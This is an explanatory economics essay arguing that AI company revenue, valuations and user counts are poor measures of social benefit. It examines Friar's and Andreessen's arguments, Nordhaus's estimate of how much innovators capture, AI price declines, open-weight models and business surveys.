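# Why AI company revenue and valuation are poor measures of benefit to society

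## The argument from AI revenue to social benefit

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their revenue, valuations and user numbers come up often in the debate over how fast AI should advance. One side treats these figures as evidence that AI already does society a great deal of good, and concludes that governments should not slow it down.

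Economists distinguish between what a company earns from a product and what the product is worth to everyone it affects. Either can be much larger than the other. For example, someone who invents a useful thing that anybody may copy earns little from it, while a firm that wins all its customers from an equally good rival can earn a fortune and add almost no value.

### The figures in December 2026

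Revenue is what customers pay a company in a given period, before subtracting costs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a summary of its filing with the US securities regulator by the Chinese business site 财经网. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI is still a private company, and the article attributes the figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

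Anthropic's revenue includes the sales that its cloud partners generate, while OpenAI's, in some of its partner channels, includes only its own share, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 explained in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Some of the $7 billion gap between them may therefore come from accounting. Companies also often quote annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year and is even less reliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. This drop of almost 30% did not reflect a similar change in ChatGPT's usefulness.

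Valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, and it depends more on the profits they expect the company to make than on those it has already made. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any stock-market listing on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

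Usage means counts of users, messages, hours or tokens (the units of text a model processes). For the bakery, it would be the number of people who eat its bread, including those who only take free samples. OpenAI announced in July that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that by December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business plans.

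About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, and the other 1.1 billion account for very little of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in February, and in August it expected about $1 billion a year from advertising. That is less than a dollar a year per free user.

### How the figures become an argument

The closest thing to an official statement linking revenue to benefit is *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026). Friar describes people using ChatGPT for homework, household budgets and making sense of health symptoms, and then taking it to work. She then discusses the company's growth and writes of OpenAI's "ability to serve customers—as measured by revenue".

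On her account, that ability depends on compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. She measures compute by the electricity it draws, which was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue.

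Friar may be right that compute was the bottleneck, but the ratio would also be steady if OpenAI had ordered compute to match the sales it expected. She notes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. In either case, the ratio compares revenue with gigawatts of compute and doesn't measure what customers got for their money.

Friar connects revenue to benefit through a principle about pricing. She writes that OpenAI's business model "should scale with the value intelligence delivers", and that spending by developers who build on its models "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". If that were true, revenue would be an excellent measure of benefit. But OpenAI bills many of these developers by usage, and a developer who pays by the token pays as much for a useless answer as for a brilliant one of the same length. Developers who get too many useless answers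 will eventually leave, so what they pay does depend on outcomes, but much less closely than Friar claims.

Friar's post concerns business strategy and does not mention regulation. The political conclusion appears earlier, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), which argues that commercial technology benefits people who do not own it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $2 billion when he wrote it, but his argument does not rely on AI sales figures. He starts from voluntary exchange, in which "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". He then cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He lists causes of death that he thinks AI can fix, from car crashes to pandemics, and concludes that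 "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He describes deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, as "a form of murder".

Friar has the numbers and no policy conclusion. Andreessen has the conclusion and a reason to think that money earned from technology is a sign of much larger gains elsewhere. Put together, they give an argument with four premises:

1. People pay for AI, so they gain from it.
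2. AI companies keep only a little of the value they create, so society gains far more than the companies do.
3. The losses that AI causes to other people are small.
4. Slowing AI down would forfeit these gains.

### What each premise involves

Economists call the gain in the first premise consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would pay for something minus what they do pay. A customer who would have paid up to $6 for a loaf of bread and gets it for $4 is $2 better off. Andreessen's remark about exchange is the standard reason to believe that consumer surplus is positive, since a buyer who expected to lose from a purchase wouldn't make it. This inference depends on how well buyers can judge what the product will do, which is easier with bread than with a new kind of software.

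On the seller's side the matching quantity is producer surplus, which is what sellers receive minus the cost of supplying the units sold. If the $4 loaf cost $3 to bake and sell, the baker's producer surplus is $1. Social surplus is the total: consumer surplus plus producer surplus, plus gains and minus losses to everyone else. When nobody else is affected, the loaf adds $3. (Andreessen uses "social surplus" for the 98% that innovators do not keep. In the ordinary sense of the term the maker's share belongs to the total as well.)

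The 2% in the second premise is the share of an innovation's benefit that innovators keep as profit, but people can easily misapply it to revenue. Multiplying Anthropic's revenue by fifty would give a quarterly benefit of almost $850 billion, but this treats all revenue as profit. Multiplying profit by fifty does not work either, because both companies reported operating losses for the quarter, so the calculation would give a negative benefit. Whatever the right share is for AI, applying a fixed ratio to a company's accounts cannot establish its benefit to society.

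Friar's plans also give reason to doubt this premise. She expects OpenAI to move towards licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices that depend on outcomes, which "will share in the value created". If a drug company switched from paying OpenAI a small fee for model access to paying a percentage of sales on each drug the model helps to discover, OpenAI's revenue could rise tenfold with the same drugs reaching the same patients. Revenue can rise because a company creates more value or because it captures a larger share of that value, and an observer cannot tell which from the total alone.

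The third premise concerns people outside the sale. An externality is a gain or loss to someone outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. For example, the baker's delivery van wakes the neighbours at four in the morning, but the loaf still costs $4. A transfer is a gain to one person that equals another person's loss, so the total doesn't change, as when one friend wins $10 from another at cards. A product can bring in a lot of revenue by helping its buyers win transfers.

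Andreessen opens his manifesto by listing what he regards as lies about technology, including that it takes jobs, reduces wages and ruins the environment. He replies mostly in general terms, arguing that markets are "positive sum, not zero sum", that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that falling prices help everyone who buys things. He also holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology created. He thereby admits that there are losses and predicts that somebody will repair them, which is a weaker defence than showing that the losses are small. He says little in this reply about how long the repair takes or who bears the loss in the meantime.

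These replies may be correct about AI, but revenue cannot help decide whether they are. An externality is by definition not included in the price, so Anthropic would report the same $16.96 billion in revenue whether the losses to outsiders were zero or enormous.

The fourth premise depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the product, company or policy in question. If the bakery closed, its customer might buy an equally good loaf in the next street for $4.50. She would pay 50 cents more and walk a little further, a much smaller loss than the $2 she gains from the bakery today. Similarly, a frontier lab's revenue comes from models already on sale, and a rule that delayed its next model would leave those on sale. The loss would be the benefit of having the next model now rather than later, which could be large, particularly in medicine. But this is different from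 the total benefit of AI. When Andreessen writes about deaths that follow from an AI "prevented from existing", he is comparing a world that has the technology with one that never gets it.

### Revenue as a lower bound

A careful defender of the argument would claim that revenue is a minimum estimate of benefit. If customers pay $17 billion for something in three months, and nobody knowingly pays more for a thing than it is worth to them, then it was worth at least $17 billion to them and probably more. The benefit to the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT without paying would be additional.

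Price cuts strengthen the case. The Straits Times noted that aggressive cuts contributed to OpenAI's recovery in 2026. When a baker drops the price of a loaf from $4 to $3.50, the baker takes in 50 cents less on each loaf and the regular customer is 50 cents better off. Unless cheaper bread draws in enough extra buyers, revenue falls while consumer surplus rises. Andreessen writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices", and by that standard a technology could be most beneficial just as its makers' sales were shrinking. Revenue could therefore badly understate the benefit.

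All of this is sound as far as it goes, but it matters what revenue is a floor for. Let *B* be the most that users would pay for a product, *R* the revenue, *C* the cost of supplying it, and *E* the net gain to everyone else, which is negative if outsiders lose on balance. Consumer surplus is *B* − *R* and producer surplus is *R* − *C*. Social surplus, *S*, is then

*S* = (*B* − *R*) + (*R* − *C*) + *E* = *B* − *C* + *E*.

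Revenue cancels out of the social surplus because the payment only moves money from buyer to seller. Society gains the worth of the product minus the resources that went into it, adjusted for effects on outsiders. If buyers never pay more than a product is worth to them, *B* is at least as large as *R*, so *S* is at least *R* − *C* + *E*. Revenue is then a lower bound on the gross value to users, but the lower bound on social surplus is revenue minus costs, adjusted for effects on outsiders. The loaf, for example, brought in $4 of revenue and added $3 of social surplus.

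The distinction amounts to a dollar for bread, but for frontier labs it removes most of the lower bound on benefit. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, and had an operating loss of $567 million after its other expenses, according to 财经网's summary of the filing. Landymore reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Taken at face value, these figures put *R* − *C* below zero at both companies.

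Those losses overstate the cost of what the labs sold. Operating costs include research and training for models that are not yet on the market. Anthropic's also included $5 billion of short-term computing purchases and nearly $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. By its own adjusted measure, the company made an operating profit of $2.46 billion. Some of what a lab pays for chips is also the chipmaker's profit, which counts as producer surplus. A fair guess at Anthropic's floor for the quarter might be a few billion dollars, far less than $17 billion.

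The benefit to users can be large even though revenue sets only a low floor on it. The case for a large benefit has to rest on what users gain beyond what they pay, which company accounts don't record. The average user may not need to gain much for the benefits to match the costs. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss together imply costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $17 each, or a little under $6 a month. ChatGPT would have to be worth that much to the average user to justify its costs, leaving aside any effects on people who don't use it. Many people would probably say it is worth more.

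## What payments for AI reveal

The first premise of the argument from revenue is that people gain from the AI they pay for. This is true of voluntary and informed purchases. Economists usually trust what people buy more than what they say they like. Most buyers of most things know roughly what they are getting, though people do regret some purchases and make others only to keep up with a rival.

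It is much harder to tell from a payment how much the buyer gains. Two people who subscribe to a chatbot for $20 a month each add $20 to monthly revenue, even though one might have been willing to pay only $21 and the other $2,000.

### Value in use and value in exchange

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished between "value in use", which is how useful a thing is, and "value in exchange", which is how much it can buy. He observed that water is as useful as anything but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal.

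Later economists explained the puzzle by valuing each unit separately. A household that uses 300 litres of water a day would barely notice the loss of one, so it won't pay much for one more, even though it would pay almost anything for the first ten. All 300 litres sell at the same low price, so the water bill is a tiny fraction of what the water is worth to the household.

In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit turned this idea into a way of measuring benefit. To estimate what roads and bridges were worth to the public, he proposed adding up the most each user would pay to use them, which economists now call willingness to pay. Toll receipts don't measure this benefit, because a free bridge collects nothing and carries more people than it would with a toll.

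### A hundred buyers

Suppose a hundred people value an AI service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month, and each subscriber costs the company $5 a month to serve. At a price of $20, the 80 people who value it at more than $20 subscribe, and monthly revenue is $1,600. These subscribers value the service at $60 on average and pay $20, so their consumer surplus is 80 × $40, or $3,200. The company makes $15 on each of them, which gives a producer surplus of $1,200.

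If the price drops to $10, ten more people subscribe and revenue falls to $900. The company is $750 worse off and its customers are $850 better off. The $100 difference comes from the ten new subscribers, who value the service at $15 on average and cost $5 each to supply.

| Price | Subscribers | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Both surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $2,250 | $3,500 |
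| $20 | 80 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $1,200 | $4,400 |
| $10 | 90 | $900 | $4,050 | $450 | $4,500 |
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 | −$500 | $4,500 |

Revenue is highest at $50, where the total benefit is the lowest in the table. Giving the service away brings in nothing and creates as much benefit as charging $10. (The best price for society is $5, the cost of supply. Below that, a few people use a service that costs more to provide than it is worth to them.)

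Revenue and benefit can also move together. If 200 people with the same range of values wanted the service at $20, revenue and both surpluses would double. Growing revenue is decent evidence of growing benefit when prices stay the same and more people buy. It is much worse evidence when prices change, and AI prices have changed a lot.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

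A customer with 10,000 such questions a month would have seen the bill fall from $3,000 to $4. The customer would have saved $2,996 a month, and OpenAI would have lost that much revenue. How much of the saving is a gain to society depends on why the price fell. If the model became that much cheaper to run, the whole saving is a gain to society. If OpenAI accepted a lower profit, the saving is a transfer from the company to its customer.

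AI revenue has grown as prices have fallen. Anthropic's rose twelvefold in a year, so its customers must be buying far more AI than before, better AI, or both. If prices fell roughly as fast as Roodman and Bye estimate, the benefit to customers may have grown even faster than revenue.

Other measurements show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu found that prices fell about 10% a year when following each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% a year when adjusting for the quality of the models on sale. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the number of tokens they used rose faster than the price of a token fell.

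All of these figures are sensitive to method. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by more than half the size of the entire quality-adjusted decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the price decline that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

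Zhu's results and Epoch's can both be right because they cover different purchases. Customers who still want what o3 could do in early 2025 can now get it for almost nothing. Those who always move to the newest model may pay as much per task as ever, so their gain has to come from better work or from tasks that no earlier model could do. The 13-fold figure has little bearing on these customers, who probably account for a large part of the frontier labs' revenue.

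### Free software and open models

When a product is free, revenue measures none of its benefit. The best-known estimate of such a benefit is for open-source software, which anyone may use and copy for free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, according to *Study*, The Decoder's news report on their paper. By comparison, the world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020.

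The larger number comes from an unlikely scenario in which open-source software vanishes and thousands of companies each rebuild the same package. In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, the software developer Whitacre (2024) objects that some company would write it once and sell it to the others. He points to an appendix in which Hoffmann and his co-authors consider this case and, by his reading, arrive at only $177 million.

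The two results differ by a factor of about 50,000. Neither measures consumer surplus, because both estimate the cost of replacing the software rather than its value to users. The $8.8 trillion is far too high as an estimate of what companies would lose, since they would find cheaper ways to cope. The $177 million seems too low, since companies would have to pay it every year for more than twenty years just to cover the cost of writing the code. The true benefit could lie almost anywhere between the two, and revenue includes none of it.

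AI has a close equivalent in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can offer the same model, so competition keeps its price near the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. In the summer of 2025, closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue.

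Many of these customers could have used a model that was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Qwen 235B, an open model, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. When Nagle and Yue simulated every customer in this position switching, average prices fell by about 70%, which would have saved customers an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025 across the whole market for model access.

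Taken literally, this means that about 70% of the revenue in that market bought nothing beyond what a cheaper model would have provided. But customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as trusting the closed models more, wanting to avoid Chinese ones, or avoiding the work of switching. Benchmarks also miss much of what makes a model useful. Nagle and Yue accept this, and treat the savings as the value that customers implicitly put on everything apart from price and test scores. The total is also uncertain because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

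They also ran the comparison in reverse and found that, if open models had not existed, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 for closed models at least as good. This leaves out any savings from cheap open models holding down the price of closed ones, so the full benefit was probably larger.

Open models' share of the tokens used on OpenRouter has since risen sharply, to 69.1% in a recent snapshot reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog. At the average prices of summer 2025, that share of tokens would bring in only about 22% of revenue.

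### When revenue overstates the gain

The service in the table costs $5 to supply and sells for up to $50. Costs are a far larger share of revenue at the frontier labs, so less of that revenue is evidence of a gain to society.

Selling below cost makes the problem worse. Suppose the service costs $30 per subscriber to supply, but the company charges $20 and investors cover the difference. Ten of the 80 subscribers value the service at between $20 and $30. Together they pay $200, get about $250 of benefit and cost $300 to serve, so society loses about $50 while the company records $200 in revenue. The other 70 subscribers still value the service at more than it costs to supply, though investors fund part of their gain.

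In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr suggested that AI prices have fallen partly because investors subsidise users, and that the decline would look much flatter with the companies' losses added in. Subsidies probably explain some of the decline. But OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue, so covering them in full would roughly double its average price, assuming customers bought as much as before. Prices have fallen several hundredfold, so doubling them would offset only a small part of the decline.

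Adding up revenue across the industry counts the same money more than once. A baker who sells a loaf for $4 may have paid a miller $1 for flour, and the miller may have paid a farmer 50 cents for wheat. Their combined revenue is $5.50, but the customer paid only $4. Similarly, part of what a programmer pays for a coding app can be counted again in the revenue of a frontier lab, a cloud company and a chipmaker.

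Some of these companies also invest in their own customers. Amazon and Google, for example, have both put money into Anthropic and sell it computing. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company's revenue rises by $1 billion even if no outside customer has paid anything. A lab can raise its revenue the same way by investing in start-ups that then buy its models. The buyers may put the servers and models to good use, but the spending reflects the investor's hopes for the company it has funded and is little evidence that anybody has benefited yet.

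Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. An executive who earns $200,000 a year might spend $200 on an AI tool for editing holiday videos, while a farmer who earns $1,000 a year might spend $2 on AI advice that saves part of her crop. The executive's purchase adds a hundred times as much to revenue. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, the farmer's $2 is as big a sacrifice as $400 would be for the executive, so her purchase is evidence of a larger benefit.

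Revenue gives too much weight to what rich people want compared with what poor people need. Consumer surplus has the same flaw, since it adds up dollars no matter whose they are. Free chatbots can help people with no money to spare, but these users add almost nothing to revenue however much they benefit, so the measurement problem remains.

### What businesses get for their money

Households buy AI because they find it useful or enjoy it. Companies buy it to increase profit, and whether anyone else benefits depends on where that profit comes from.

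In a competitive market, what companies would pay can match the benefit to the public quite well. Suppose software that predicts demand saves each bakery in a town $1,000 a month in unsold bread and costs $300 a month. If all the bakeries buy it, competition will push them to pass the remaining $700 on to customers through lower prices, leaving the bakeries no more profitable than before. Each bakery would still pay up to $1,000 for the software, because without it, it would have higher costs than its rivals. That $1,000 equals the $300 the seller receives plus the $700 customers save.

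For this to work, the bakery has to know how much the software saves. The saving must also come from using less flour and labour, not from taking customers from the bakery next door. Finally, customers need to be able to notice a drop in quality and go elsewhere. A phone company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot might save $5 a call while wasting twenty minutes of each caller's time. If long contracts stop callers from leaving, the company has good reason to keep paying for the chatbot.

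Weak competition can also make business demand understate AI's benefit to society. A company without rivals bases what it will pay for AI only on its own profit, so the amount does not include what customers gain if AI leads the company to cut prices or improve its product.

Companies probably do not know how much they are getting from AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Only 37% said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding it across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant, while 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive.

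AI spending by the other 63% of organisations may still have produced benefits. Some may be unable to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects their profits. Others may be like the bakeries, whose savings went to their customers. Employees may also keep some of the gain by doing the same work with less effort, a benefit that does not appear in the accounts. But people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity, and more than four in ten of those who rated theirs were top executives, who may well have approved the spending.

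These organisations do seem to think AI is worth buying. Around 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, although 20% said costs were already limiting their use of it. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If a company cancels a $100,000 licence and spends $60,000 on AI to build a replacement, AI revenue rises by $60,000, but the company is at most $40,000 better off.

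Software also gives researchers their best chance to follow AI's output from one stage of production to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their work changed. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They also made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

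Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to the steps that still need people. An AI agent can write a new feature in minutes, but somebody has to review it, decide whether to include it and prepare the release. Their estimates imply that AI output is a poor substitute for this human work, so producing more code mainly lengthens the queue for review and release.

New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the study covers, which include Apple's and Google's. But total usage of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which many of McKinsey's respondents were making.

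These results don't fit well with Friar's claim that developers' spending grows in direct proportion to outcomes, since much of the code they pay for never reaches a user. The tools can still be worth their price, because a 30% increase in releases could easily be worth more than a few thousand dollars of tokens to a company that pays each programmer $150,000 a year. But a 17-fold increase in the company's bill would not be evidence that the benefit had grown as much.

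In July 2026 Friar proposed that companies judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar". Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* lists the four questions she wants them to ask: whether AI is completing work that matters, what each successful task costs once retries and human review are included, how often the work is right, and whether each dollar achieves more as usage grows. Companies would not need to ask these questions separately if their spending already tracked outcomes as closely as she wrote in January.

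Axios points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so the company has an interest in drawing attention away from token prices. The proposal is still sensible, because the cost of a successful task is much closer to what buyers care about than the cost of a token. Many companies have little idea of either. Axios mentions an executive who oversaw an accidental bill for Claude of half a billion dollars in a single month, which is hard to call an informed purchase. That bill is about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter.

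A company that answered all four questions would still learn only what AI does for the company itself. It would count a reviewed contract as a success whether or not the deal is good for anyone else. Some companies that have looked closely at their costs now send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can handle them and keep frontier models for the hardest work. If a company moves half of its AI spending to a model that does the same tasks equally well for a tenth of the price, its AI bill falls by 45%.

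## How much of an innovation's value its maker captures

Andreessen's claim that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nordhaus studied American business from 1948 to 2001 and asked how much of the gain from new technology went to companies as profit and how much went to their customers through lower prices.

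Because nobody has a list of the benefits and profits of every innovation from those years, Nordhaus built a simple model of how an innovator makes money and used national statistics to estimate how much innovators kept.

### A better oven

The model starts with a competitive industry in which the price equals the cost. Suppose every bakery in a town spends $4 on each loaf, including a normal return for its owners, and sells it for $4. One baker then invents an oven that cuts her cost to $3. If nobody could ever copy the oven, she could still charge about $4 and keep the whole saving, but if everybody could copy it at once, competition would push the price down to $3 and she would keep nothing.

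Nordhaus assumes that the innovator keeps a share of the saving, α. If the old cost is *C*₀ and the new cost is *C*₁, the new price is

*P* = *C*₁ + α(*C*₀ − *C*₁).

When α is 7%, the loaf sells for $3.07. The baker makes 7 cents more than her costs, and her customers save 93 cents.

Her share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the oven and somebody invents a better one. In the model it decays at a rate λ, so after *t* years she keeps αe^(−λ*t*) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, her 7 cents falls to 5.7 cents after one year, 2.6 cents after five and less than a cent after ten. The saving is permanent, and the part the baker loses goes to her customers.

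Real industries have a steady stream of innovations. Let *h* be productivity growth, the rate at which innovation cuts costs each year. If the cost today is *C*, then *t* years ago it was *C*e^(*ht*), and innovation was cutting it by *hC*e^(*ht*) a year. Innovators still keep αe^(−λ*t*) of those old savings. Adding up what they keep from all past years gives their profit on each unit sold today:

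∫₀^∞ αe^(−λ*t*) × *hC*e^(*ht*) d*t* = α*hC* / (λ − *h*).

Dividing by *C* gives the profit margin from innovation, α*h*/(λ − *h*), if λ is larger than *h*. The margin is higher when innovation is faster (*h*) or innovators start with a larger share (α), and lower when that share decays faster (λ). In Nordhaus's example, α is 20%, λ is 8% and *h* is 1.8%. The margin is 0.2 × 0.018 / 0.062, or 5.8%, so something that costs $100 to make sells for $105.80.

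### From productivity to 2.2%

To estimate α, the share of an innovation's value that its maker captures, Nordhaus checked whether profits were higher when productivity grew faster. His data cover all private business except farming, which he excluded because land makes up too much of its capital. He regressed capital income, as a share of total costs, on the growth of multifactor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). In one version, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with a capital income share about 0.4 points higher, which he converts into an α of 7.8%. Across eight versions, he puts α between 5% and 10%, and he uses 7% as his central estimate.

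Nordhaus could not estimate α and λ separately from the data, so he assumed that λ was 20% a year, which fits how quickly companies stop renewing their patents. Other estimates range from 10% to 25%. The choice of λ has little effect on the estimated profit margin, because a faster decay requires a larger starting share to explain the same profits. Doubling λ to 40%, for example, roughly doubles the estimates of α. Nordhaus's results imply productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. With that rate and his central values for α and λ, the formula gives a margin of 0.07 × 0.013 / 0.187, or about 0.5%. On average, American companies earned an extra 50 cents or so from innovation for every $100 they spent on production.

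A more serious problem is that productivity and profits both rise in booms and fall in recessions, for reasons that have little to do with innovation. Nordhaus tried modeling year-to-year changes but dropped that version because it gave nonsensical results, such as negative decay rates. When he used ten-year averages, which smooth out much of the business cycle, the share of value that innovators captured (α) was still only 9% to 10%. The business cycle therefore probably doesn't explain why the share is so low.

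The last step is to compare the innovator's total future earnings from the innovation with society's total future gains. Nordhaus assumes that the economy grows 3% a year and discounts future gains at 10% a year. A saving of $1 a year that grows with the economy is then worth about $14 today. The innovator gets 7 cents of the first year's dollar, and her share shrinks by 20% a year, so her part is worth about 26 cents today, or 1.8% of the total. Nordhaus reports 2.2% from the same inputs without showing his calculation, and his estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

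The share is this low because customers keep benefiting for decades after the innovator stops profiting. In the first year, the innovator keeps 7% of the value and everyone else gets the rest (a ratio of about 13 to 1). Andreessen's 50 to 1 ratio covers an innovation's whole life, but much of the technology that frontier labs sell is less than a year old.

### Why multiplying revenue by fifty fails

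The 2.2% leaves out the cost of making the product and a normal return on the money invested in it, so society pays far more than that for innovation. People have mistaken the figure for revenue since Nordhaus first published it. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, took it to mean that society "pays a paltry $2.20 for every $100 worth of welfare" it gets from innovation.

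With the new oven, the baker's revenue is $3.07 a loaf and the total gain from her invention is $1 a loaf. Multiplying her revenue by fifty would put the gain at $153.50. Her revenue is about three times the gain, even though she keeps only 7% of the gain, because most of the revenue pays for flour, wages and the oven.

Multiplying profit by fifty would fail even for a profitable company, because Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return for an investment of that risk. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research and earns back $11 billion a year later, but investors could have made the same 10% on an equally risky investment. The lab's accounts show a profit of $1 billion, but by Nordhaus's definition it has captured nothing. The correct figure to multiply would be the extra profit a technology earns over its whole life, which no AI company can know yet.

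Even with that figure, fifty might be the wrong number for AI, because Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the whole economy and the share varies a great deal between industries. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper by its publisher, the NBER, contrasts weather forecasting with pharmaceuticals. Anyone can use the knowledge behind a better forecast, so its producers keep almost none of the gain, while a company with a strong drug patent may keep a large part.

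The average also shows little about who inside an industry gets the money. Nordhaus counts profit at any American company, whether it invented something or supplied the inventor, but treats an inventor's salary as a cost. If a lab paid a researcher $50 million for an idea, she would capture $50 million of its value, and his method would count none of it.

Productivity statistics leave out most harm to outsiders, so the other 98% does not measure the net benefit to society. Lead in petrol made engines run better for decades while the exhaust poisoned people. The statistics could reflect the better engines but not the poisoning. They can also leave out some benefits. Nordhaus notes that price indexes may not capture the value of new products, in which case productivity has grown faster than the official figures show.

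### Estimates from other methods

For a single technology, researchers can try to measure the benefit directly. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, did this for HIV drugs in the United States. Life expectancy after infection rose from 19 years in 1979, before the drugs existed, to 34 years in 2000. They calculated that someone infected in 2000 would need about $740,000 in extra income to be equally well off with the 1979 odds of survival.

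The drugs were worth nearly $1.4 trillion across all past and future patients. Philipson and Jena put the makers' sales at $74 billion and the cost of producing the drugs at 15% of that, which leaves them with $63 billion, or about 5% of the surplus. Nordhaus's definition of what makers keep is narrower because it also subtracts the cost of research.

The total value was about 19 times the revenue, so a large multiple of revenue can sometimes be right. But few products save their buyers' lives, and Philipson and Jena chose one of the great successes of modern medicine. They also credit the drugs with the whole improvement in survival, although other treatment improved too. However, they probably overstate what the makers earn, because they assume that sales continue forever at the level of 2000, when patents still protected the drugs. *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Technology Assessment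 Procedures* reports the same HIV estimate. It also applies a similar approach to existing studies of more than 200 drugs, and again finds that makers keep a small share.

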